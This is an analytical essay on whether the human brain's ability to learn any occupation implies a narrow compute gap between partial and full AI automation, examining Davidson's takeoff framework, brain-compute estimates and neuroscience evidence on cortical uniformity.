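# Can One Human Brain's Ability to Learn Any Job Show That General AI Is Cheap?

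## Background: partial automation, full automation and the compute between them

AI forecasters disagree about how large the step is from AI that can do part of human work to AI that can do all of it. One argument for a small step is that people all have the same kind of brain, which can be trained for nearly any occupation, and that this training is short compared with the years of learning before it. Some forecasters infer that an AI with the same ability to learn could take over most occupations with little extra training compute. A bolder version of the argument adds that AI able to do a fifth of all work is already close to having that ability.

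### Compute, work and learning

"Compute" means the amount of calculation that a computer does. It is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses. These numbers are so long that people write them in powers of ten, so 1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so four orders of magnitude are a factor of 10,000.

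A developer can improve an AI system by using more chips or by using better algorithms, which reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both gives four times the effective compute.

A task is one piece of work, such as proofreading a document or checking a proof. An occupation is the bundle of tasks that an employer trains and pays one worker to do. AI can do a few tasks in each of hundreds of occupations and still be unable to do all the tasks in any of them.

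Learning ability is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and instruction. Competence is what the system can already do, however it acquired the skill. A chess program plays chess superbly but can't be taught to file a tax return, while a bright school-leaver can do very few jobs but could learn most of them. The argument from the human brain is about learning ability, whereas forecasts of automation mostly measure competence.

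### Davidson's two milestones

The usual framework for measuring the step from partial to full automation comes from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) by Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson wanted to know how quickly AI would go from economically important to able to replace all human thinking at work. He defines partial automation as the point at which AI can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and full automation, which he also calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the point at which it can readily perform practically all of them. He admits that 20 percent is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

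Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at and listening to the fault, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second. Only the physical movement is excluded. Driving also counts, because software is easy to connect to a steering wheel and the hard part is deciding where to steer.

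Tasks differ in importance, so he weights them by pay. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the formula:

weight of a task = what people earned in 2020 while doing it ÷ everything people earned in 2020

A worker's earnings from a task are the hours spent on it times the hourly wage. World output is about $100 trillion a year and labour receives about half, so AI at the 20 percent mark could do work worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson is looser in an 80,000 Hours interview, *How quickly AI could transform the world*, where he supposes that drivers earn $2 trillion a year and calls this 2 percent of tasks. That is their share of world output; by the report's formula it would be about 4 percent. The report fixes the weights at 2020 values because automation lowers the price of a task. Farming fell from nearly the whole economy in 1500 to under 5 percent of it now, so if the weights followed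 current pay, AI could take over most work and still appear to be doing little.

AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and rearranging the workflow, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Because it allows a year, the definition partly measures a system's ability to learn as well as its current competence. If a firm could train a general system on its own records in a few months and then hand over the work, the system would presumably already count as readily performing the task, even though it cannot do it yet.

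When Davidson forecasts dates, he uses the stricter phrase "readily automate", which also requires enough chips to run a copy of the AI in place of every worker on the task. In his simulations, a shortage of chips for running AI rarely holds automation back, so the two measures mostly move together.

These definitions don't require one system to do everything. A collection of narrower systems can achieve full automation, and the *Takeoff speeds report* describes this as the more natural reading of the framework, although Davidson expects a single system that can do everything to follow soon afterwards. The argument from the brain, by contrast, is about a single system that can learn any job. Developers might reach full automation by training many specialised systems without ever building such a system, and the cost could be quite different.

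### How wide is the gap?

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI for full automation than for partial automation. Davidson estimates the gap at 4 orders of magnitude and considers anything from about 1 to about 8 plausible. He estimates that, using 2020 algorithms, training would require 1e32 FLOP for partial automation and 1e36 FLOP for full automation.

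The upper figure is based on Bio Anchors, an earlier study by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate the compute needed for AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her median was 1e35 FLOP, and Davidson raised it by one order of magnitude because full automation is a harder target. The lower figure is the upper one minus the gap. For comparison, the largest training run by mid-2022 had used about 3e24 FLOP.

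No one has observed either milestone, so he had to estimate the compute gap between them from indirect evidence. The table shows his tentative reading of each piece of evidence and the weight he gave it, from 1 to 5.

| Evidence in the *Takeoff speeds report* | Effect on the gap | Suggested size (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needs differ between domains | Wider | About 5; 8 plausible | 4 |
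| Some tasks may need long-horizon training | Wider | Over 5 | 2 |
| Gains from compute within one domain | Wider | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability among people | Narrower | 2 to 3; 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Brain size and ability among animals | Narrower | About 3; 1 plausible | 2 |
| Practical barriers to automating part of a job | Narrower | No figure | 4 |

The compute gap between partial and full automation also cannot be wider than the distance from existing AI to full automation. Davidson thought that even a 1e27 FLOP system would fall short of the 20 percent mark, so he took the gap to be under 9 orders of magnitude.

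The figure for differences between domains starts from Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of successive GPT models' benchmark scores, in which the first benchmark passed 90 percent with about 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute than the last. Davidson reduced this to 3, partly because newer training methods make better use of compute. He then added 2 back because researchers choose benchmarks that are about as hard as current models can manage, and paid work has not been selected this way. Evidence from game-playing systems also suggests large differences between domains. AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), was about as large as the first GPT model but took about 10,000 times as much compute to train.

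Horizon length, in the long-horizon row, is roughly how much experience a system must process before it is clear whether a change in its behaviour helped. A system gets feedback on the next word of a sentence at once, but may wait months for feedback on a business plan. A one-month horizon is about 5 orders of magnitude longer than a ten-second one, and if each training example takes that much more compute, so does the training run. Davidson gave this little weight because he found the concept's usefulness debatable and did not know whether the two milestones would differ in horizon.

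Brain size gives a much smaller estimate. Studies of brain volume and IQ led him to guess that a 10 percent larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive 10 percent increases, or about 110 points. That would raise a person's IQ from 45 to 155, and he supposed it would take them from being able to do less than a fifth of all cognitive tasks to practically all of them. When developers make a model ten times larger, they also give it about ten times more data, so training takes 100 times as much compute and the gap is 2 orders of magnitude. However, people with larger brains do not get extra years of experience. If AI could also improve with size without more data, the gap would be only 1 order of magnitude.

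This extrapolates a long way from a correlation based on small differences between people, and Davidson himself calls a version of the extrapolation heroic. It also has a larger problem: it treats ability as one quantity that rises evenly across all tasks, while AI's abilities are very uneven. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. A system this uneven might be able to do 20 percent of paid work while still far from competent at the rest, so Davidson raised the estimate based on human differences to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude. The compute gap is narrow if machines gain skill across the board, as people with more ability tend to, and wide if they gain it one domain at a time.

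The last row is based on the difficulty of automating only one part of a job when its parts depend on each other. An AI that can do that part may therefore be nearly able to do the whole job.

### From the gap to years

Davidson converts the compute gap into time by dividing its size by the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of the money spent on the run, the FLOP that each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

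His simplest version leaves out AI's help with AI research. Developers can gain about one order of magnitude just by putting a larger share of the world's AI chips into a single run. After that, only the other sources of growth remain, and they add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, the remaining 3 take about 8 years. With a gap of 2, the remaining 1 takes 2 to 3 years. Halving the gap from 4 to 2 therefore cuts the time by roughly two-thirds.

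The move from partial to full automation speeds up once AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. Davidson's full economic model puts it at about 5 years with his best-guess inputs. When he ran the model 10,000 times with varying inputs, the median was about 3 years, and the middle 80 percent of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

If full automation requires a fixed 1e36 FLOP, a narrow compute gap between partial and full automation delays both. Partial automation comes too late to speed up research by much, so full automation comes later than it would with a wide gap. Governments and workers also get less warning of full automation, because less time separates the two.

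The calculation assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to reach full automation with the methods of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. If learning the way people do requires a method that no one has found yet, orders of magnitude of compute are a poor measure of the remaining distance. Davidson also does not treat data and training environments as separate inputs, which is a serious omission when the question is how a system learns an occupation. He lists both points among the framework's limitations.

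These estimates date from 2023, and later work has changed the dates far more than the gap. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a slightly smaller median gap of 3 to 4 orders of magnitude. Another author's *Takeoff speeds update*, written after OpenAI's o1 model of late 2024, keeps the gap at 4 orders of magnitude but lowers the compute needed for full automation from 1e36 to about 2e32 FLOP. It also projects that effective compute will grow about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in the original. At that rate, crossing the gap takes about 4 years, and full automation arrives around 2030 instead of 2040. The lower compute estimate is not new evidence about the size of the gap, because the update assumes that the models of late 2024 could do 2.5 percent of AI research tasks and then uses Davidson's own estimates of the distance from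 there to 100 percent.

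## The argument, premise by premise, and its arithmetic

Davidson does not include the argument from a brain that can learn any job in his evidence on the compute gap, or among the reasons for a small gap that he lists in his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* But the idea that one kind of mind can learn any trade is much older than computers.

### From the street porter to the superintelligent 15-year-old

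In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith compared a philosopher with a street porter. He thought the two had been very much alike for their first six or eight years, and that habit, custom and education accounted for most of the difference between them as adults. He argued that people's different talents are often a result of the division of labour rather than its cause.

John B. Watson, the psychologist who founded behaviourism, went much further in the 1920s. He wrote that if he had a dozen healthy infants and full control of their upbringing, he could take any one of them at random and train the child to be a doctor, a lawyer, an artist or a thief, whatever its talents or ancestry. He admitted in the same passage that he was going beyond his facts, but added that his opponents had been doing so for thousands of years. Some children may never be able to become surgeons, but the argument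 about AI needs only the weaker claim that surgeons, plumbers and tax lawyers all have the same general design of brain.

Nils Nilsson (2005), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?*, turned this into a plan for AI research. He argued that real human-level AI must be able to automate most of the tasks that people do for pay. He proposed building general-purpose, "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of the thousands of human jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each task. He would start with a system that had minimal, although still extensive, built-in abilities and could improve through learning.

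Twenty years later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), described a similar goal in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He thinks the term AGI has misled people. Researchers coined it as a contrast to narrow AI, such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, came later, and more of it made models better at nearly everything. The term and pre-training together encouraged people to picture a finished system that can already do every job. Sutskever points out that a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning, which means picking up lasting skills while working.

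Sutskever therefore imagines building a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know very much and could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, described this as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then suggested that copies of the AI could learn different jobs and pool what they had learned into a single model able to do them all, which no human workforce can do.

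In the Future of Life Institute's September 2023 interview *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, Davidson suggests something similar, that a superintelligent system could fit itself into a business and learn whatever it needed on the job. He uses this to explain why firms might adopt such AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. To explain why the compute gap could be small, he instead cites the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and the brains of chimpanzees and people.

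The argument below is a reconstruction that combines claims different people have made for different purposes and adds the steps needed to get from them to a statement about compute.

### Five premises and two conclusions

1. One design of brain can learn nearly any occupation.
2. Learning any one occupation costs little compared with the learning that all occupations share.
3. Developers could build an AI that matches this ability to learn.
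4. The AI's training costs would have the same shape as a person's, with a large shared cost and a small further cost for each occupation.

Conclusion A: once an AI with human-like learning can do one job, extending it to nearly all jobs is cheap.

5. AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks is already close to being such a learner.

Conclusion B: the compute gap between partial and full automation is narrow.

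Premise 1 is about learning any one occupation. A brain that can do that may still be unable to learn all of them, and nearly everyone learns one or a few. The difference between "any" and "all" matters a lot if one system has to hold every skill at once, but not if a separate copy of the AI does each job.

Premise 2 compares the amount of shared learning with the amount of occupation-specific learning. Shared learning is what a person acquires once and uses everywhere, such as seeing, handling objects, speaking, reading and dealing with other people. Occupation-specific learning is further training, such as what a school-leaver needs to become an electrician. The boundary between them is partly a choice. Brewers, nurses and farmers all use some chemistry, so one could treat school chemistry as shared learning or as the first stage of training for each occupation. The more of it one treats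 as shared, the less further training each occupation seems to require.

Sutskever thinks evolution has given people a big head start in vision, hearing and movement, but probably not in mathematics and coding, which are too recent. An AI without that head start must make up for it during training, so it has more shared learning to do than a child. This supports conclusion A, because each further occupation is then a smaller fraction of the total, but it also makes the first such learner more expensive to build.

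The support for premise 3 is human learning, which Sutskever treats as proof that machines could learn as well as people do. That seems right as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't establish when researchers will find the method or how much computation it will need. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than people think, which could make the task harder. In his view, the models of late 2025 still generalised "dramatically worse than people".

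One could grant all this and still doubt premise 4. An AI might become as good as people at every occupation, but with training costs that are structured differently from a person's. According to Sutskever, AI companies have whole teams that produce new environments for reinforcement learning and add them to the training mix. If developers need a new set of environments for each occupation, training for each one could be expensive. Pre-training has a cost structure closer to a person's, since a single large run improves a model at many things at once.

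The size of the compute gap depends only on the ratio between the compute for shared learning and the compute for learning each occupation. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson says that AI systems train on millions of days of experience, whereas a 17-year-old has lived for about 6,000 days. Suppose an AI needs a thousand times as much experience as a person for both the shared learning and each occupation. Training it then takes a thousand times as much compute, but the step from one job to the next is the same fraction of the total. If the AI is inefficient only at learning new occupations, that fraction becomes much larger.

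Unlike the other four premises, premise 5 infers learning ability from competence. The two are easy to confuse because they usually go together in people, but Sutskever gives an example where they don't. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, only more so. Contest results alone would not show who had practised more. Similarly, an AI might do a fifth of all paid work because it learns new work easily, or because its developers gave it vast amounts of practice at exactly that fifth.

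One can therefore consistently accept conclusion A and reject conclusion B. Suppose specialised systems reach the 20 percent mark, and a human-like learner arrives only after another thousandfold increase in effective compute. The learner might then take over the remaining occupations with almost no extra compute, as conclusion A predicts. The compute gap between partial and full automation would still be at least 3 orders of magnitude, nearly all of it needed to reach the learner.

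### Why this is not the argument from brain size

Both arguments start from brains and can lead to the conclusion that the compute gap is narrow. The argument from brain size compares different brains to see how much more a larger one can do. The argument here keeps the brain's design fixed and compares what a person can do before and after learning an occupation.

Davidson gives a short version of the brain-size argument in the 80,000 Hours interview. He says that giving AIs a brain ten times bigger could easily take them from doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. He compares this increase to going from chimpanzees to humans and then making the same jump again. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says a chimpanzee's brain is about a third of the size of a person's, so two such jumps would make a brain roughly nine times bigger, which is close to his figure of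 ten.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, applies the same reasoning to differences among people and gets a gap of less than 1 order of magnitude. Alexander doubts the comparison because AI could already do things that people of low ability cannot, which is much the same reason Davidson gives.

Either argument could fail without the other. If brain size made no difference to ability, Davidson's comparison with chimpanzees would fail, but an ordinary school-leaver could still train as an accountant in a few years. If every occupation took forty years to learn, premise 2 would be false, but the comparison with chimpanzees would be unaffected.

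They do share a weakness, which *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on Davidson's report, explains. The reviewer pictures all intellectual work as a landscape. The area of each region is the size of its market, and its height is how hard the work is for AI compared with economically competitive people. The compute gap is the difference in height between the easiest useful work and the hardest, though Davidson starts measuring a little higher, once AI can do 20 percent of the work. A scaled-up primate brain would pass human ability in most respects at about the same time, because all primates have a similar cognitive architecture. AI has a different architecture, so the reviewer expects it to become useful in many domains well before it overtakes people in all of them.

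The reviewer does not treat this as conclusive. People are slower than cheetahs and falcons but make up for it with ingenuity, and an AI that was far superior in enough domains might similarly make up for its weaknesses elsewhere. Still, the objection affects premise 5 as much as the comparison with chimpanzees. If a person can do a fifth of all jobs, we can infer a good deal about what else that person could learn, because so many other people with the same kind of brain have learned other things, but we have no comparable experience with AI.

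The reviewer also disagrees with how Davidson combines his evidence. Tasks differ in how much intelligence they demand from people and, separately, in how much harder they are for machines than for people. IQ and brain size measure only the first difference, so the reviewer regards the brain-size figure as a lower bound on the compute gap, possibly a very loose one. Davidson appears to average the lower bounds, but the reviewer thinks one should take roughly the largest when they disagree. On this view, a small estimate from human brains is no reason to reduce a large estimate from AI's uneven performance across domains.

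### The cost of learning every job

The first four premises are definite enough to put into numbers. Let B be the cost of shared learning and c the further cost of one occupation, which can differ from one occupation to the next. Suppose that a single system learns everything, and that it reaches partial automation by learning the easiest fifth of occupations. Then

gap = log10[(B + all c) ÷ (B + c of the easiest fifth)]

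The logarithm converts the ratio into orders of magnitude, so a ratio of 100 is a gap of 2.

If every occupation takes the same resources to learn, this gap cannot exceed log10(5), or about 0.7. Without shared learning, learning all the occupations takes five times the resources of learning a fifth of them. Shared learning adds the same amount to both totals, which brings their ratio closer to 1. The gap can be larger only if the remaining occupations take more resources on average than the easiest fifth.

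They presumably do. As an illustration, suppose B is 100,000 waking hours, which is about 17 years at 16 hours a day, and there are 1,000 equally valuable occupations. They take an average of 4,000 hours to learn, or about two years of full-time work. The easiest 200 take 40 hours each, or one working week, and the longest takes 20,000 hours. These are round numbers chosen to show how the formula behaves, not measurements of how long people train. Counting whole occupations is also a simplification, because Davidson's milestone is about tasks, and AI could reach it by doing part of the work in every occupation.

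| What the developer trains | Partial automation (hours) | Full automation (hours) | Gap (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system that learns every occupation | 108,000 | 4,100,000 | 1.6 |
| Separate copies, counting only the largest run | 100,040 | 120,000 | 0.08 |
| Systems with no shared learning | 8,000 | 4,000,000 | 2.7 |

If one system learns all 1,000 occupations, the average occupation requires 4 percent as much learning as the shared part, B, as premise 2 requires, but all of them together require forty times as much as B. So a small amount of learning per occupation does not by itself make the total small. The true total would probably be smaller than this, because the formula treats occupations as if they had nothing in common beyond B, when a system that has learned nursing has also learned part of medicine. On the other hand, learning one occupation might damage skills acquired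 in another, and preventing that could add to the total.

Separate copies avoid most of the problem. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman, whom Davidson thanks for introducing many of the framework's core ideas, points out that developers can copy software freely. With twice as many computers, they can run two instances of an AI worker in different jobs. A developer could therefore do the shared training once, copy the result 1,000 times, and train each copy for one occupation. The most training any copy needs, including the shared part, is then B plus 20,000 hours, which is only 20 percent, or 0.08 orders of magnitude, more than a copy needs for an easy job.

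Together, the copies still need 4.1 million hours of learning. The gap looks small because it counts only the largest single run. Davidson's framework also counts only the largest run and allows a collection of specialised systems, so the figure for separate copies is the closest match to his definitions. The total is the relevant figure for how much learning it would take to automate the whole economy.

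Davidson's simplest calculation uses a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a gap of 1.6 orders of magnitude takes four years to cross, while a gap of 0.08 takes about ten weeks.

Davidson also allows firms a year to put the AI to work, which could reduce even the ten weeks. An AI running continuously has 8,760 hours in that year, so at human speed it could complete the average 4,000-hour training in less than six months. On this reading, a human-like learner would count as able to do most occupations once it finished its shared learning, before it had learned any of them. The exceptions would be occupations that take more than a year of continuous learning. The longest, at 20,000 hours, would take more than two years, unless the AI ran faster than human speed or several copies pooled their experience.

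The bottom row of the table removes all shared learning. The easiest fifth of occupations then take 8,000 hours and all of them take 4 million, a ratio of 500. Separate systems give the same ratio, because the longest occupation takes 20,000 hours, 500 times the 40 hours for an easy one. This extreme case is hardly realistic. A person can learn to stack shelves in 40 hours only because they already know how to see, walk and follow instructions, and a system without shared learning would have to learn all of that as part of the job. The row shows how much B narrows the gap.

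Smaller changes to B matter too, because the last job adds proportionally less when an AI has to learn more before it can do any job. If shared learning took 10,000 hours and everything else stayed the same, the gap would be about 2.3 orders of magnitude for a single system and 0.5 for separate copies. If it took a million hours, the gaps would be 0.7 and 0.01.

### From waking hours to FLOP

Converting hours into FLOP requires an estimate of how much computation a brain does. The usual source is Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a 2020 study by Joseph Carlsmith. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP per second is needed at under 10 percent.

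Carlsmith relies most on a method that adds up the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals. He finds it most plausible that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. He thinks simple models of what makes a neuron fire would fit within this range. The computation involved in learning, which is what the argument here is about, plausibly fits as well, though he is much less sure of that.

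Carlsmith also estimates the whole brain's computation by scaling up neural networks that predict the output of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. This method suggests 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP per second, which he treats as weak evidence that his main range is too low. Shulman's rule of thumb is closer to the central figure. He says in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that one H100, an AI chip costing tens of thousands of dollars, may offer computation comparable to a human brain.

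At 1e15 FLOP per second, the 100,000 waking hours of shared learning take 3.6e23 FLOP. Learning an average occupation takes 1.4e22 FLOP, or 4 percent of that. The percentage is the same at any brain speed, because both totals rise in proportion to the speed. Across Carlsmith's main range of brain speeds, shared learning could take anywhere from 3.6e21 to 3.6e25 FLOP.

These numbers are small by the standards of AI training. The largest training run by mid-2022 had already used about eight times the central figure for shared learning. Carlsmith's examples include Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion and performs about 4e17 FLOP per second. It could run through 17 years of waking brain activity in ten days, and the training for an average occupation in ten hours, if the experience could also arrive 400 times faster than normal. That is perhaps possible for reading, but not for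 watching how patients respond to a treatment.

No developer has trained a human-like learner in ten days, because estimating the computation needed to run a brain does not provide the software. Carlsmith warns that creating and training such a system is a substantial further challenge, and that training a system means running it many times. The Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

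Davidson's estimate for full automation, 1e36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, is about 12 orders of magnitude above the brain-based figure for shared learning. His estimate is for methods that researchers already had, whereas the brain-based figure assumes a method as efficient as human learning, along with whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. The brain-based figure could describe the compute needed for a human-like learner only after someone had found such a method.

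### The cost of the weaker AI

So far the AI at the 20 percent mark has itself been a human-like learner that happens to have learned only the easy jobs. That is what premise 5 asserts, and without it there is no reason to write the weaker AI's cost as B plus a little. Let its whole training cost be A, however it reached the milestone. If separate copies of a human-like learner then complete the automation,

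gap = log10[(B + longest c) ÷ A]

In the worked example, the numerator of this fraction is 120,000 hours of brain activity, or 4.3e23 FLOP. If A is 100,040 hours, the gap is 0.08 orders of magnitude, as before. If A is 1,200 hours, the gap is 2. If A is 12 hours, or 4.3e19 FLOP, the gap is 4, which is Davidson's best guess. Premises 1 to 4 are compatible with all of these values. They describe how people learn and how an AI would learn if it learned like people, but they set no minimum on the compute needed by an AI that works in some other way.

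Some work has turned out to need very little computation. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did long calculations by hand. Shulman observes in the 80,000 Hours interview that machines overtook them with a tiny amount of computation compared with the brain, because people are so badly suited to multiplying and dividing lots of numbers. A firm can now buy the work of millions of such clerks for almost nothing, but the machines that overtook them could not have learned a second occupation.

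Arithmetic was never a fifth of the economy, so automating it cheaply does not show that 20 percent of paid work is cheap to automate. But separate successes could add up to that milestone. By the report's formula, driving makes up about 4 percent of cognitive tasks, so five successes of that size would be enough. If each came from its own specialised system, A could be far below B, and none of the systems would need a 15-year-old's ability to learn any trade.

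The figure of 0.08 is therefore best read as a lower bound, much as the reviewer reads the IQ evidence. Training a human-like learner and teaching it 200 easy jobs is one way to reach partial automation, and if another way costs less, developers can use it and the gap widens. Even the lower bound depends on a human-like learner being the cheapest way to do all work. If specialised systems could cover the hardest occupations for less than B, the numerator would also shrink.

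An AI that does 20 percent of all work could also take more compute to develop than a human-like learner. Suppose that developers build the weaker AI with inefficient methods and 1e26 FLOP of physical compute, and that someone later discovers how to learn as a brain does. The human-like learner then takes less than 1 percent of the physical compute that the weaker AI took, so the gap between them is negative. Measured in effective compute, the discovery would instead count as an increase of unknown size. Sutskever mentions the same difficulty in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He says that if researchers find a whole new way of training models, it becomes ambiguous whether to call that scaling or a better use of resources. Conclusion B holds only if the AI that does a fifth of all work already uses the method that a human-like learner needs, or one that can be turned into it with little additional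 compute.

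## Whether the human brain is one general learning system

Premise 1, that one design of brain can learn nearly any occupation, could be true of two quite different designs. The brain might use a single learning method for everything from plumbing to tax law, in which case an AI developer would need to find one method to copy it. Or the brain might be a collection of specialised parts that evolved for separate purposes and together happen to cover the work people do. Copying it could then mean reproducing dozens of parts, and finding one of them might not help much with the others.

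### A cortex that looks much the same everywhere

The idea of a single method comes mostly from research on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles perception, movement, language and planning. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex works in a similar way. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, the visual cortex processes vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and much the same circuit could process sound if it received signals from the ears.

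Mountcastle thought the cortex consisted of many copies of one processing unit, the column. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, part of his evidence was that earlier researchers had counted about 110 neurons in each tiny vertical cylinder of cortex, whatever the region.

*The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that recent work has supported neither a uniform cortex nor a standard column. The primate visual cortex has about 270 neurons per cylinder. In monkeys, for example, neurons have more complex branches in the later visual areas than in the first. The boundaries between columns are also hard to find. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* gives an example in which 90 percent of synapses connect to neurons more than 100 micrometres outside the column.

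These findings are evidence against the column, but they are weak evidence about how the cortex learns. Two artificial neural networks can differ in size and wiring and still learn by the same rule, so two regions of cortex might too. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, that would not show that every region learns the same way.

Mountcastle's claim was also narrower than it sounds. In the passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he distinguishes it from Karl Lashley's "equipotentiality", the theory that one part of the cortex can stand in for another. Cortical regions could share a method and still not be interchangeable, because each connects differently to the rest of the brain.

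### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

A more direct test is to change the signals that a region receives. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with newborn ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that the surgery damages a normal destination of nerve fibres from the eyes and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grow into the auditory thalamus, and the auditory cortex develops with visual input.

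Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared four of these animals with three normal ferrets. Neurons in a normal visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer the same angle sit together in patches. The rewired auditory cortex developed the same kind of neurons, with equally sharp preferences, but their layout was cruder. In a normal visual cortex, patches for different angles meet at points called pinwheels. The rewired cortex had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, against 4.5 in the normal animals, and its patches were larger and less regular.

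The group also tested whether ferrets could use this input. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how the researchers rewired only one side of the brain, then trained each ferret to go left when it saw a light on its normal side and right when it heard a sound. They then showed a light to the rewired side. If the ferrets had interpreted activity in their auditory cortex as sound, they should have gone right, but they went left.

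*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that damage to the normal visual pathway made no significant difference to how well the ferrets responded to these lights, whereas destroying the rewired auditory cortex abolished the ability. The ferrets were therefore using auditory cortex to see. They did not see as well as normal ferrets, because cells in the rewired cortex responded more weakly to light and the animals could not make out such fine stripes. Sur told Reuters that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (Bioprocess Online, 2000).

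The neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer doubt that the auditory cortex acquired a new function. The main behavioural test only required the ferrets to detect a light, a task that doesn't depend on the map of angles. They think the auditory and visual areas are similar enough to perform the same basic operations on whatever signals arrive. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked with the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and lacks the features that the primary sensory areas share.

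This explanation weakens the idea of a single method less than the paper's title suggests, because an operation that works on both light and sound is close to what Mountcastle proposed. But the evidence from ferrets covers only two senses, and most of the differences between an accountant's brain and a nurse's are outside the primary sensory areas.

Brain injuries in human infants are stronger evidence against a cortex that can learn anything anywhere. After a stroke around birth, a baby's healthy brain regions have a whole childhood to learn the work of the damaged ones. Yet Makin and Krakauer report that recovery is often poor and most of these children have lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception. Some children who lose language areas on the left side of the brain still learn to speak normally, using the matching areas on the right. But those areas already do some language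 processing in healthy people, so the children seem to be strengthening an existing ability.

### How much is built in?

In the 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell extends the idea of a single method to the whole brain. A universal learning machine starts with some assumptions about the world, a basic measure of what is good or bad for it, and a learning algorithm. It must learn nearly everything else. Cannell thinks evolution gave people the machinery for learning and reward, a rough brain layout, and a small library of simple circuits. The cortex does most of the processing, while the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn which parts of the cortex to use for each task.

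He contrasts this with the "evolved modularity" of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as many specialised programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate.

Cannell relies heavily on the ferrets, and on blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans suggest that they process the echoes largely in the visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer dispute this kind of evidence too, arguing that blindness may simply strengthen weak signals from hearing and touch that sighted people also have. The changes are also mostly in higher visual areas, which may never have been purely visual.

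He also points out that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the visual cortex when trained on suitable images. He calls this a computational proof that the brain uses one learning algorithm. It seems to me 

to show something weaker. If many algorithms produce the same features, the features can't tell us which one the brain uses, or whether it uses only one.

The size of the genome is a better argument, although people draw opposite conclusions from it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it can hold at most 6e9 bits. The brain has roughly 1e14 connections, and specifying the target of each one among 1e11 neurons takes 37 bits. Listing them all would therefore take 3.7e15 bits, about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold. Cannell concludes that nearly all the detail in an adult mind must come from learning.

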